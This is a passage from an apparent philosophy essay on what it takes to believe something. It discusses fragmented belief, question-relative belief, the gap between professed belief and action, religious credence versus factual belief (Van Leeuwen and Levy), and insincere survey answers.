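David Lewis had already described a case of this kind from his own life in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On Hintikka's model, Lewis would have believed every proposition, but he got around town quite well. He thought this was because his beliefs came in separate fragments, each of them consistent, and different fragments guided him on different occasions. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never drew the absurd conclusions that follow from them together.

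In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) turned this idea into a way of describing a whole mind. They start with the reverse phone book, which hackers prized in the early 1980s because it listed entries by number instead of by name. It held the same information as an ordinary phone book, but a hacker who had a number could use it to find out at once whose it was. Memory works similarly. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says straight away that she is the person in 23-H, but he struggles to answer when asked who lives in 23-H.

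If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we seem to predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo replace the single statement with a table that pairs each kind of task with the information available for it. Their best-known example is a puzzle: name an English word that ends in "mt". Many people who have spelled "dreamt" correctly all their lives fail to come up with it. For someone who is stuck, a short version of the table would be:

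| Task | Information available for it |
|---|---|
| Write "dreamt" in a letter | "Dreamt" is an English word, spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |
| Say whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | The same |
| Name an English word ending in "mt" | Nothing that helps |

The solver already had the information that "dreamt" ends in "mt". On Elga and Rayo's account, when she finds the answer, that information becomes available for a new task, and the third row of the table changes to match the others.

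These tables suit the relevant-settings view because they include the setting in the description of what a person has in mind. They can also distinguish people whom ordinary belief reports describe in the same way. Suppose one witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard, and another witness does the reverse. Both are "confused about the beard", and both "believe he had a beard and believe he didn't", but a detective could not use either description to predict which witness would do what.

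A table does not by itself determine what its owner believes. Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole table, and reject the simpler view that a person believes whatever appears in at least one row. Following Schwitzgebel, they attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of the dispositions associated with it, though how many are enough remains open. The person stuck on the puzzle therefore still believes that "dreamt" ends in "mt".

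If the table had a separate row for every question anyone might ask, it would list what the person does without explaining any of it. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to stay systematic. They leave open whether one table is objectively correct or whether tables are models that theorists should judge by their usefulness. If they are models, whoever draws one up has already chosen which differences between settings to record.

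### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, objects that fragmentation makes belief too capricious. Suppose Mary eats beans every day because she thinks a daily helping will keep her healthy. This is a good explanation only if her belief guides her on ordinary days, not just when some separately specified condition activates it. Hoek prefers to tie each belief to a question, an approach Seth Yalcin had developed earlier. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, describe belief on this approach as relating a person to a question and an answer, not just to a proposition.

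A question in this sense is a way of dividing up the possible worlds. "What month is it?" divides them into twelve groups, and someone who believes it is March has ruled out eleven. William III asked himself whether there would be war and had an answer. He never divided possible wars into nuclear and conventional ones, so he had no belief about nuclear war, even though a proposition about it follows from one he did believe.

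On Hoek's account, a belief guides a decision when the decision raises the question that the belief answers. The person stuck on the puzzle can answer "How do you spell 'dreamt'?", which is what she needs when writing a letter, but not "Which English words end in 'mt'?". In Hoek's other example, Juliet finds a smudged phone message, recognises the last four digits as Romeo's and rushes to his house. When nobody answers the door, she goes to a phone booth and dials the first six digits, but cannot remember the last four. All along, she could answer "Whose number ends in 6300?" but not "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?".

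Yalcin put no constraints on how a person's answers to different questions fit together. Hoek requires a minimally rational person's answers to the parts of a question to match her answer to the whole. A question is part of a bigger one if any complete answer to the bigger one settles it. Any date settles the month, for example, so if she thinks it is 13 March, she thinks it is March. Similarly, if she has a view on how old Alice and Bob are and another on how old Bob and Carmen are, the two must agree on Bob's age. But she does not have to ask any particular question, so she can miss a consequence of her beliefs because she never raised the question it answers.

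This constraint brings back part of the old problem. *Idle Questions*, by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, describes Chip, who knows by heart that the security code on his debit card is 107. Any answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is a prime number, so "Is the code prime?" counts as part of that question. On Hoek's account, Chip must therefore believe that his code is prime, and that it is the 28th prime, merely because he knows the code. The paper describes a similar difficulty with the phone booth example. Juliet believes that Romeo's number starts with 212-529, as an answer to "What is Romeo's number?", and that it ends in 6300, as an answer to "Does it end in 6300?". Hoek's rule for combining answers implies that she believes the complete number, so she should be able to dial it.

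Fragmentation also has trouble explaining degrees of difficulty. Schwarz points out that a typical chess player can combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows of do not account for this. He suspects that there may be no simple general theory of when people retrieve and combine what they know. Even without such a theory, Joe's eggs and Chip's security code are counterexamples to the strict standard.

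### How much coherence a believer needs

If a person could believe *p* while accepting nothing that follows from it, we would have no basis for attributing the belief. Davidson illustrated this with a dog that barks up an oak tree, apparently because it thinks a cat is there. He thought the dog could not believe that the cat is in a tree unless it also had many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. He had no fixed list in mind, but he held that without a good number of such beliefs, there is no reason to say the dog's belief is about a tree. Even someone who thinks he was wrong about dogs can accept the point for people. If a man says that whales are mammals but denies that they are animals, we start to wonder what he means by "mammal".

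Christopher Cherniak proposed in 1986 that ordinary explanations of behaviour assume only minimal rationality. As Hoek summarises it, minimally rational people generally see the direct consequences of their beliefs and avoid blatant contradictions, but the harder an inference is, the less likely they are to draw it. Someone may know that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday, yet look in his diary and conclude that he is free on Wednesday evening. His beliefs conflict in a familiar way, but he cannot easily believe that he is both free that evening and due at Sarah's party then.

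It is surprisingly hard to require the easy inferences without requiring the hard ones as well. Elga and Rayo give a short proof for credences. A person who sees that A₁ obviously implies A₂ should be at least as confident of A₂ as of A₁. If each statement in a long chain obviously implies the next, her credences must satisfy

credence(A₁) ≤ credence(A₂) ≤ ... ≤ credence(Aₙ),

so she must be at least as confident of the last as of the first. Mathematical proofs are chains of this sort, and their conclusions are often far from obvious.

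Elga and Rayo's solution is to require each easy inference only when the person is attending to the sentences involved. In their example, Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that wins £100 if a long sentence built from "it is sunny" and "it is windy" is true. At first glance, Watson thinks it might well be true. Then he examines it piece by piece. One part, that it is either sunny and not windy, or sunny, is equivalent to "it is sunny". Another is equivalent to "it is windy", and the remaining part is that it is not both. These can't all be true, so he declines the bet. Each step was obvious once he looked at it, but he was not irrational for having missed the contradiction beforehand.

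How much a person comes to believe without any such steps may also depend on how the mind stores information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if beliefs are like a map, moving a mountain changes its distance from everything else at once, whereas if they are like sentences, the person has to work out each new distance. The map view more easily explains how one change of mind can alter many beliefs without effort, while the sentence view more easily explains how people end up with inconsistent beliefs.

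The proposals don't specify exactly how much coherence belief requires, but they overlap more than the disputes between them suggest. Someone who believes *p* has to accept consequences so close to *p* that if she rejected them, she would seem not to understand it. She should also accept other easy consequences when she is thinking about them. Missing any other consequence is only weak evidence that she doesn't believe *p*, until somebody points it out to her. Daniel's treatment of the busser may at first be like Joe's failure to multiply thirteen by twelve. Once his grandmother has drawn his attention to it and he has agreed that equal respect should cover the busser, he can no longer explain further condescension by saying he missed the connection.

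### "If you believed that, you would act differently"

The strict standard's demand about action usually turns up as an argument: if you believed *p*, you would do X; you don't do X; so you don't believe *p*. The conclusion follows from the premises. The trouble is that the opening "if" is rarely true of a person unless several other things are true of her as well:

- Her desires and her other beliefs favour doing X, as Ana's had to favour setting off for the bakery.
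- X would not cost her more than she is willing or able to bear, in money, effort, embarrassment or broken habits.
- She has noticed that *p* gives her a reason to do X, and this comes to mind when she could act on it.

Sometimes all of these assumptions are safe. Hoek remarks that if you see someone calmly sipping tea, you can reasonably infer that they don't believe it is poisoned. Nearly everybody wants to live, putting the cup down is easy, and nobody needs a long chain of reasoning to see that drinking poisoned tea is dangerous.

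The argument that a subject lacks a belief because they failed to do X can be close to conclusive or nearly worthless, depending on the extra premises. Suppose an observer starts with a credence of 0.5 that the subject believes *p*, and that nobody who lacks the belief does X. If only one believer in a thousand would fail to do X, seeing the subject fail to do it lowers the observer's credence to about 0.001. If nine believers in ten would fail to do X, because it is burdensome or because the connection rarely occurs to them, the credence falls only to about 0.47.

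Religious people are often accused of not really believing what they profess. Suppose Ruth says that people who die without faith in Christ will suffer for ever. She plays cards every Thursday with her neighbour Frank, an atheist in his eighties, and has never mentioned religion to him. A critic says that she cannot really believe it, since she would tell Frank if his house were on fire. Her silence could have other explanations. She may think that pressing an old man will only harden him, or that God gives faith and she cannot argue people into it. She may be too cowardly to start an awkward conversation, or she may never have applied the general doctrine to Frank.

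The critic can test these answers. If Ruth thinks pressure would backfire, we might expect her to pray for Frank, look for a gentler opening, or lie awake worrying about him. If she hasn't made the connection, she should be shaken when someone makes it for her. If she shows none of these signs, her silence becomes much better evidence that she doesn't believe the doctrine than it was alone. She could still say that she is calm because she trusts God's judgment, which is a sincere and long-standing part of many believers' faith. It would help the critic to know whether she said such things before anybody challenged her. The critic also has to rule out that Ruth believes the doctrine but doesn't care enough about Frank to tell him, which is less charitable but explains her silence equally well.

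Eating meat raises the same issue about moral belief. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, Luise distinguishes agreeing with an idea from taking it seriously, which means updating one's other beliefs to fit it and then acting on them. For example, Luise says that accepting "animals can suffer" should move people towards thinking veganism is good, and then towards eating fewer animal products. Many people accept the idea but don't take one of these steps. Luise describes them as agreeing with the idea but failing to take it seriously, so on this way of talking, eating meat does not show that they lack the belief.

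This seems right for the belief that animals can suffer. A man who eats chicken every day and believes that chickens feel pain needs further premises to conclude anything about whether to eat them: that their pain matters morally, that farms cause a lot of it, and that what he buys makes a difference. He can reject any of these premises and still believe that chickens feel pain, as he would show by taking an injured one to a vet.

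The judgement "It is seriously wrong to eat factory-farmed chicken" is more closely tied to action, so if he says this, his lunch is harder to reconcile with his believing it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Others think that a depressed or thoroughly selfish person can. Both sides can allow for ordinary weakness of will, and a man who feels guilty, keeps resolving to stop and votes to ban battery cages recognisably believes it but has a bad habit. The critic has a better case for doubting the man's belief if he takes the chicken when an equally good vegetarian dish is free and in front of him, and feels nothing about it afterwards, since cost and habit then explain much less.

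### Reporting a consequence that the subject never drew

So far the critic has inferred what people do not believe from what they fail to do. People also infer that someone does hold a belief because it follows from what she has said. Under the strict standard, this inference would always be legitimate. In *Belief or consequences*, a paper on the meaning of the verb "believe", Tancredi and Sharvit (2022) think it is often legitimate, but for a different reason.

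Tancredi and Sharvit imagine Mary, who writes on a test that 2+2 = 1+4 and that 1+4 = 7. Her teacher could truly say "Mary believes 2+2 = 7". The teacher could also truly say "Mary believes 2+2 = 5", although Mary never wrote this and would presumably deny it. On their account, "Mary believes *p*" is true, as judged by a speaker or hearer, if that person can infer *p* by accepting one or more of Mary's beliefs for the sake of argument. The inference may also use premises that only the judge accepts. The teacher infers "2+2 = 7" from Mary's two answers, and infers "2+2 = 5" by adding her own knowledge that 1+4 = 5 to Mary's claim that 2+2 = 1+4.

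Hintikka's model also makes both reports true, but only because Mary's beliefs cannot all be true, which in the model means that she believes everything. The model would make it just as true that she has a belief about whether some power of an imaginary number is a real number, though she has never heard of either kind of number. Tancredi and Sharvit avoid this result by starting from individual beliefs rather than from everything Mary believes at once, and by restricting which steps of inference count. A judge cannot use the permitted steps to get from Mary's sums to a belief about imaginary numbers.

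If they are right, some belief reports describe what follows from a person's beliefs rather than what is on her mind, and critics can easily confuse the two. Suppose the critic says that Ruth believes Frank will suffer for ever, which he infers from her doctrine and his own prediction that Frank will die an atheist. His report may be true for the same reason as the report about Mary. But it gives him no reason to expect Ruth to behave as if she had drawn that conclusion herself. If he takes her quiet Thursdays as proof that she rejects the doctrine, he is relying on his own inference, which she may not have made.

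Like the four-step argument, Tancredi and Sharvit's proposal makes the truth of a belief report depend partly on the attributor, but it depends on her factual beliefs rather than her view of what matters. For example, the truth of "Mary believes 2+2 = 5" depends partly on the teacher's beliefs about arithmetic. Evidence that the attributor contributes to a report's content is therefore not enough to show that attributing a belief is partly an evaluation.

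## Which settings count

Ruth's critic had to decide whether Ruth was silent at the card table because she lacked the belief or because something else kept her quiet. We face the same decision whenever someone fails to act on what they apparently believe. The relevant-settings view needs a way to tell these cases apart, because a person can have a disposition without showing it.

### Umbrellas and circuses

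Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, contrasts two people who don't do what we would expect. A woman who believes that the day will be sunny is normally disposed to leave her umbrella at home, but one morning she takes it because she needs a prop for an exercise in her acting class. She still has the disposition. She would leave the umbrella at home if she were thinking of it only as protection from rain, and she will leave it there if her teacher cancels the class.

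Suppose someone doesn't buy a ticket when the circus comes to town. If he is ill, he may be as fond of circuses as ever. But if he has a persistent delusion that ringmasters are assassins hired to kill him, this explains why he stays at home today and also suggests that he isn't disposed to go to circuses at all.

The difference that matters between the sick man and the deluded man seems to be that the sick man can't get to a circus, while the deluded man thinks he has a reason to avoid circuses. Illness isn't an excuse merely because the sick man would go if he were well, since the deluded man would also go if he lost his delusion. Nor is it enough that illnesses tend to pass, since someone who has spent ten years in bed may still long to see a circus. The woman has a reason to carry her umbrella, but it has nothing to do with the weather.

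The deluded man, who thinks the ringmaster is waiting to kill him, may still believe that a circus is the best entertainment there is. Under Stalnaker's formula, we ask what would satisfy his desires if all his beliefs were true. If the ringmaster really were waiting to kill him, he would do well to stay at home. So a failure to act can show that someone isn't disposed to do something without showing that he lacks a belief that usually leads people to do it.

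An excuse also has to fit the rest of what a person does. Tumulty describes Colin, who has agreed with his partner to share the housework equally and talks warmly about the arrangement, but is slow to do the laundry or the dishes. If we learn that he has asthma and that cleaning products make him wheeze, he seems to have a good excuse. But if we then learn that he doesn't mind washing the car with a powerful scented detergent, the asthma can't be the whole explanation, even if it is real.

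Frances has a better excuse. She knows that her friend Harry's birthday is on 13 April and that he likes people to remember it, but she is overwhelmed with work and doesn't call him. If you had asked her in early April when his birthday was, she would have told you, and then realised with horror that she had forgotten it. She had the information, but it didn't come to mind when she needed it.

### Are there normal conditions?

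Perhaps we can handle all these cases by saying that people who believe *p* act in accordance with it under normal conditions. A chemist can list the normal conditions for dissolving salt, for example that the water is liquid and doesn't already hold all the salt it can. We might try to list similar conditions for belief, requiring that the person be awake, sober, well and free from threats.

Nobody would think of putting acting classes on that list, and endless other things could make a person carry an umbrella on a sunny day. We could add "and nothing else interferes", but then we need to know what counts as interfering. If interference is whatever stops someone who believes *p* from acting on it, we can't use the list to find out whether she believes *p*, because anyone who fails to act could believe *p* but be in abnormal conditions.

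Reading "normal" as "usual" raises two problems. A Muscovite who privately condemned Stalin's purges might have been unable to speak freely for years. His usual conditions would then be ones in which he had to praise Stalin, and his praise wouldn't show what he believed. We also sometimes learn most about people from unusual conditions, for example from what they carry out of a burning house.

A more promising approach is to look for evidence of interference that doesn't depend on whether the subject believes *p*. A timetable can confirm that there is an acting class, and a doctor can confirm an illness. We can then see what the person does once the interference has gone. We don't have to decide beforehand whether the woman expects sunshine, but we do have to assume other things about her mind, such as that she knows the class is today and wants to do well in it. The circle between belief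 and desire therefore remains, but we can check those assumptions against other things she says and does.

This works for the umbrella, but it won't settle every case. As Tumulty reports, Schwitzgebel thinks it is sometimes unclear whether an explanation excuses someone for not showing a disposition or means that he doesn't have it, and that we should accept these grey areas. Suppose a manager says that junior staff deserve credit for their work. He gives it generously when he is rested, but he is genuinely tired four days out of five, and then he takes the credit himself. A colleague might reasonably say that someone who believed this would act on it even when tired, while an old friend who sees him on holiday might treat the tiredness as an excuse. They could agree on how he behaves in each condition and still disagree about which conditions are normal for judging him. In such a case, the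 facts about the subject don't determine which settings count, which is the third step of the four-step argument.

### Treating a claim as true for a purpose

People can also act as if something is true without believing it. Suppose a defence lawyer thinks her client is probably guilty. In court she builds her argument on his innocence and challenges every witness who suggests otherwise. If the courtroom were the only setting that counted, the relevant-settings view would imply that she believes he is innocent. Outside court, though, she would act on her suspicion, for example by not leaving him alone with her savings.

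Philosophers say that the lawyer accepts that her client is innocent. L. Jonathan Cohen, who wrote a 1992 book on the distinction between belief and acceptance, took belief to be a disposition to feel that *p* is true when one considers the matter, and accepting *p* to be adopting a policy of using it as a premise. The lawyer can decide to adopt that policy, but she can't make herself feel that her client didn't do it.

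In the same year, Michael Bratman distinguished the two by the settings in which they operate. He held that a person's beliefs form the default background to all her planning, but that in a particular context she may adjust that background by taking for granted something she does not believe. In one of his examples, someone planning to build a house has a range of estimates for the cost. Because he is afraid of running out of money, he plans as if the cost will be at the top of the range, but he would name a lower figure if offered a bet on the actual cost.

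Bratman's distinction is easier to combine with the relevant-settings view because it doesn't rely on feelings. It also suggests that if we suspect someone only accepts *p*, we can look for signs of a different opinion even in the setting where *p* seems to guide them. The lawyer's real opinion affects what she does in court as well as outside. She may advise her client not to testify, and avoid a question because she fears the honest answer. Her policy of treating him as innocent has no similar effect on what she does at home.

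### Factual belief and religious credence

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, uses Bratman's idea to argue that "belief" covers at least two attitudes. One is factual belief, the ordinary attitude people have toward claims like "dogs have noses". The other is religious credence, a reverential attitude that forms part of a person's identity. "Credence" here does not mean a degree of confidence.

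Van Leeuwen says factual beliefs have three distinguishing features. First, contrary evidence tends to remove them whether or not the person wants it to. Second, they supply the background for reasoning within other attitudes. Someone who imagines Michelangelo's *David* falling into the sea goes on to imagine it sinking because she believes that marble sinks. Third, they are independent of practical setting, so they guide behaviour in every setting where their content is relevant to what the person is doing.

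The relevance condition matters because Van Leeuwen has beliefs about Napoleon that don't usually affect how he orders pizza, but would if the shop offered a discount for knowing Napoleon trivia. If he were only imagining that he was Napoleon, he would not tell the shop so to get the discount. His definition, too, relies on excuses, since it makes an exception for lapses such as forgetting. Without that exception, Frances would not have a factual belief about Harry's birthday, because the belief failed to guide her on the day it mattered most.

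He finds evidence for setting independence in a 1996 study of make-believe by Golomb and Kuersten. Adults and children pretended to have a picnic, using a piece of Playdough as a cookie, and then an adult took a real bite out of it. The children were surprised, and some were disconcerted, so they must have still believed it was Playdough while they played. That belief influenced them during the game, much as the lawyer's opinion of her client influences her in court.

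Van Leeuwen thinks religious credences resemble imaginings in this respect. They guide people during rituals, in sacred places, when they face illness or death, and when something challenges their identity, but much less at other times. His main example comes from Rita Astuti and Paul Harris, who in 2008 asked Vezo people in Madagascar whether a dead person could still see, think and so on. People who first heard a story involving ancestral rituals were more likely to say yes than those who heard a naturalistic description of a corpse. Harris and a colleague had found a similar difference among Spanish children.

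Van Leeuwen argues that if there is only one kind of belief, we have to attribute very strange beliefs to the Vezo, such as "if I am in a ritual, the ancestor can see" and "if I am in a naturalistic setting, the ancestor is a lifeless corpse". He finds it simpler to say that they factually believe the ancestor is a lifeless corpse and have a religious credence that the ancestor can see. People at the ritual still carry the body, as they would any object that cannot move itself, so the factual belief continues to guide them there.

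He doesn't rule out another explanation. Elga and Rayo's tables would list one piece of information as available when a person thinks about tombs and another when they think about bodies, without treating them as different attitudes. We don't need a special attitude to spelling to explain why someone can spell "dreamt" but can't think of a word ending in "mt". Also, the Vezo study compared people who had heard different stories, so it shows that the story affected what people were likely to say, but not that individuals went back and forth between two views.

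Some religious beliefs seem closer to Van Leeuwen's factual kind. Talmont-Kaminski (2016) gives the example of rain dances in *Religious credence is not factual belief*, a commentary with the same title as the original paper. People perform rain dances to get rain, so they can see whether a dance has worked, and they need to reason about how the ritual's details affect its success. There are also devout people who try to act on their faith at every waking moment. Van Leeuwen replies in *Working for Faith* that their effort supports his distinction, because nobody has to make an effort to act on an ordinary factual belief. This is true of the belief that a chair is in the way, but less clearly true of the belief that smoking causes cancer, which many smokers struggle to act on.

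### Levy on ordinary beliefs that also depend on settings

Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, thinks Van Leeuwen underestimates how much ordinary beliefs vary. In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017), Levy argues that beliefs on many subjects guide people in some contexts but not others. For example, adults who have studied mechanics at college often fall back on untrained intuition when they predict how something will move. In a blog post from the same year, he adds that people who have studied evolution at college often draw conclusions about nature that conflict with it. They find the theory hard to think with, though they don't reject it. Levy explains this by processing fluency, meaning how easily someone can bring an idea to mind and use it, which varies with context.

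In *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen replies that Levy has chosen the wrong comparison. A physicist catches a falling ball without calculating when it will land, because the calculation is too slow. But the idea that God is watching is easy to understand, on a Tuesday as well as on a Sunday. Van Leeuwen prefers to compare religious people to children in a playground. A child who is pretending that red blocks are cookies will hand you a block if you ask for a cookie, but once the game is over she is more likely to give you a real one.

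Van Leeuwen also says that many of Levy's examples, such as people's estimates of how likely they are to buy a ferret, are not factual beliefs in his sense. But if a state must guide behaviour in every relevant setting to count as a factual belief, nobody could ever find a factual belief that depends on its setting. Levy's examples would then show that much of what educated people believe about science falls outside the category. Van Leeuwen is willing to say that theoretical and political beliefs may need separate treatment. Still, if someone wants to know whether her doctor believes in evolution, it doesn't help her much to hear that the doctor lacks a factual belief in this technical sense.

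In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, Levy (2024) relies less on fluency and more on what people believe and whether it is on their minds. He borrows Ramsey's description of beliefs as maps by which we steer. A pirate's treasure map that says "30 paces from the big palm tree" is hard to follow, but it is still a map. Similarly, most Christians have only a vague idea of what it means for God to be three persons in one, so they can do little differently because they believe it. They leave the details to theologians, just as most people who believe in evolution leave the details to biologists.

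The belief that God is watching isn't vague in this way. Levy's better answer here is that people act on the belief when something reminds them of it, and that a belief doesn't have to influence everything automatically. Van Leeuwen cites Daniel Dennett's observation that people who believe God is always watching do things they would not do if their mothers were watching. The comparison doesn't show that the belief is of a different kind, because people who believe in an invisible observer lack the constant reminder that a mother in the room provides.

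In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, a reply to the psychologist Joseph Sommer, Levy gives a larger role to deference, which is taking the word of people we think are better placed to judge. Sommer had argued that people cling to certain beliefs and disagree about them because the evidence is scattered or far away. Levy thinks this explains less than Sommer claims, since we often need to defer even when all the evidence is in front of us.

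His example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host, who never reveals the prize, opens another door and offers the chance to switch. Most people think it makes no difference, but switching wins two times out of three. When Marilyn vos Savant explained this in *Parade* magazine, she received more than 10,000 letters telling her she was wrong, some from people with doctorates in mathematics. The letter writers had all the information they needed, but would have done better to defer to her. A reader who did defer might ignore a persuasive argument against switching, and could seem immune to evidence while being reasonable.

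Levy adds that people who defer often learn little more than a sentence, so they don't know how to act on it. He thinks this can happen with moral beliefs too, and says it is hard to know exactly how to act consistently with the belief that all people are equal. This might excuse some of Daniel's behaviour, but Daniel doesn't need an expert to tell him how to be polite to a busser. Levy accepts that deference doesn't explain every failure to act. Someone who says that a crime is going on at a particular address knows what acting on that would involve.

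Ryan (2024), in *Credo in unam credentiam*, argues that religious beliefs differ from standard beliefs in their content but are the same kind of state. A review of Van Leeuwen's book *Religion as Make-Believe* allows that some people plausibly do have religious attitudes of the kind he describes. They choose their doctrines and don't regard them as factual, much as a child pretending that a banana is a telephone knows it is a banana. Levy and Van Leeuwen could each be right about different people in the same congregation.

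### Sundays and the call to prayer

Both appeal to field studies of whether people behave more religiously at religious times. Malhotra (2008), in *(When) Are Religious People Nicer?*, studied how bidders in online charity auctions responded to an appeal to keep bidding "for charity". Religious people were more likely to respond than non-religious people, but only on days they visited their place of worship. The pattern did not appear when the appeal gave a reason other than charity.

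Duhaime (2015), in *Is the call to prayer a call to cooperate?*, suggested that the Christians in Malhotra's study might simply have been more likely to spend Sunday relaxing with their families. The comparison with other appeals is partial evidence against this, since people with more free time should respond to those as well. But a pleasant afternoon with family might specifically make people more charitable.

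Duhaime avoided the problem by working with shopkeepers in the markets of Marrakesh's old city, who can hear the Islamic call to prayer five times a day. He gave them one choice between options that differed in how much went to charity. Every shopkeeper who chose while the call was audible took the most charitable option. Of those who chose in the 20 minutes after it, fewer than half did. The call lasts only a few minutes, so the first group was presumably small and the exact figure of 100 per cent may not mean much. But how the shopkeepers were spending their day can't easily explain such a quick change.

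Azim Shariff and colleagues found in a 2015 meta-analysis that religious reminders generally make religious people behave more generously or cooperatively, although several individual studies have found no effect.

Van Leeuwen takes the shopkeepers' behavior as evidence that they don't factually believe God is watching. He thinks that if they did, they would be about as generous after the call as during it. On Levy's account, they believe it all day, but the belief guides them only when they have it in mind. The auction fits both accounts too. Perhaps the bidders don't really believe that God wants them to give to strangers and only follow a Sunday custom, or perhaps they do believe it and going to church reminds them of it.

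These explanations are hard to separate because Van Leeuwen says a religious reminder can itself put someone in a religious setting, so he can call anything Levy counts as a reminder a change of setting. To decide between them, researchers would need people who have the belief in mind outside any religious setting, can see that it bears on what they are doing, and still ignore it. If many believers did this, forgetfulness would not excuse them.

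Both sides also face the problem that Malhotra and Duhaime measured generosity, which depends on desires as well as beliefs. A shopkeeper might be equally sure all day that God is watching, but care more about pleasing God while the call is audible. Only his desires would change, and his belief would be as steady as Ana's belief about the bakery.

### "Think" and "believe"

Van Leeuwen has also looked for his distinction in how people talk. With Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann, he asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences with words corresponding roughly to "think" or "believe". They report in *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021) that people in all five places tended to use different verbs for religious and matter-of-fact beliefs. English speakers, for example, are more likely to say that someone "thinks" there is beer in the fridge and "believes"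 that God exists.

People might choose "believe" just because the sentence mentions God, so researchers have also kept the sentence the same and varied the story around it. In one experiment, participants completed the sentence "John ____ that many Egyptian boys died in a plague". They chose "believes" more often when John's view came from a religious story than when it came from a history expert.

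If Van Leeuwen is right, people use the two verbs because they recognise two attitudes. Levy thinks they are responding to differences in content. Keeping John's sentence the same doesn't fully rule out Levy's explanation, since a reader of the religious story may suppose that John also thinks God sent the plague. The choice of verb could also reflect how disputable the speaker considers the claim. In any case, these experiments measure how people describe others, which leaves open whether John would act on his opinion outside church. A speaker who says he "believes" it could accept either answer.

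### Political claims in surveys

What people tell a pollster about politics may also not match what they would say or do elsewhere. In experiments in 2008 and 2012, John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as how the economy had changed under George W. Bush. Paying people small amounts for answering correctly, or for admitting they didn't know, sharply reduced the gap between the two groups' answers.

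On one interpretation, many of the unpaid answers were ways of cheering for a party, and people gave their real opinions once they were paid for correct answers. On another, partisans believe the party's version when they are talking about politics and set it aside when they stand to lose something by being wrong. Levy suggests that the paid participants may instead have given the answers they thought the researchers regarded as correct. A voter who thinks that the government invents its economic figures could still give the official answer to earn a dollar.

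A study by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) makes this explanation less plausible. They showed people two unlabelled photographs, of the crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration and the obviously smaller crowd at Donald Trump's, and asked which crowd was larger. There had just been a public argument about the size of Trump's crowd. Levy reports that 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the Trump photograph, and that Clinton voters and independents did not show the same tendency. Robert Ross and Levy replicated the finding in 2023.

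People could answer this question just by looking, so it is very unlikely that many of the 15 per cent believed the emptier picture had more people in it. More probably, they recognised the photographs and wanted to support Trump. But their answers don't show what they believed about the event itself. Someone might sincerely believe that Trump drew a record crowd, suspect that the photograph was taken at a misleading moment, and choose it to make that point. He would believe the claim about the event in the settings where he argues about it, but he would not believe his own answer about the picture. Also, 85 per cent of Trump voters did not choose the Trump photograph.

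Some people give silly answers to surveys. In 2020 a US government survey suggested that 4 per cent of Americans were swallowing bleach to prevent or treat COVID-19. Leib Litman and colleagues (2023) got a similar result, but then removed people who failed checks on their sincerity, for instance by reporting that they had died of a heart attack. Nobody was left after they also removed people who had clicked the wrong answer or swallowed a cleaning product by accident.

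Levy, Ross and colleagues did something similar with conspiracy theories in 2024. They invented a story that the Canadian armed forces were breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of the 104 people who endorsed it, 68 per cent also said that global warming was a hoax, compared with 14 per cent of the 940 who rejected it. So about a third of the people who called global warming a hoax had also endorsed the raccoon story. Excluding everyone who endorsed that story lowers the apparent rate of belief in the hoax from about 19 per cent to 14 per cent. That still leaves a substantial number of people who may well have meant it, whereas almost nobody who rejected the raccoon story said that 5G towers spread the coronavirus.

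Millions of Americans told pollsters they believed "Pizzagate", the story that senior Democrats were abusing children at a particular pizzeria in Washington, D.C., but few of them did anything about it. Sommer pointed out that some believers lived far away and that intervening would be dangerous. Levy calculates that if the polls were accurate, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance, including thousands of gun owners and some police officers. He argues that if so many people nearby had truly believed that children were in danger at a known address, some of them would have organised a rescue. He attributes much of the inaction to insincerity, citing a study in which Lopez and Hillygus (2018) flagged 55 per cent of the professed believers as probably insincere. For those who pass such checks, we still have to decide which settings count.

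The other 45 per cent need a different explanation. Some may have become so absorbed in an exciting story that they mistook imagining it for believing it, which is what Levy means by a "shmelief". Others may have believed it but thought they could do nothing on their own and that the police were part of the conspiracy. We would then expect them to act on that belief in safer ways, such as warning friends with children to stay away from the restaurant. If they didn't even do that, we could no longer excuse their inaction by pointing to the danger.

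Many survey answers come from people who had no opinion until someone asked. Levy's example is the claim that Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia. A respondent who has never heard the claim may say yes just because it seems like the sort of thing she would do. He might say yes again the following month, and people who share his politics might reliably do the same. But if he never thinks about the claim between interviews, a pollster who reports it as his belief is counting only one setting, the interview.

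## How stakes change what counts as treating a claim as true

Partisans who changed their survey answers for money may not have meant the answers they gave without pay. But higher stakes can also change what people do when they are sincere and just as confident. Someone might take a friend's word for when a party starts, but check for herself if the same friend told her when her flight leaves. On the relevant-settings view, whether she believes her friend about the flight depends on whether the relevant settings include those where a mistake would have serious consequences.

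### Queueing at the bank

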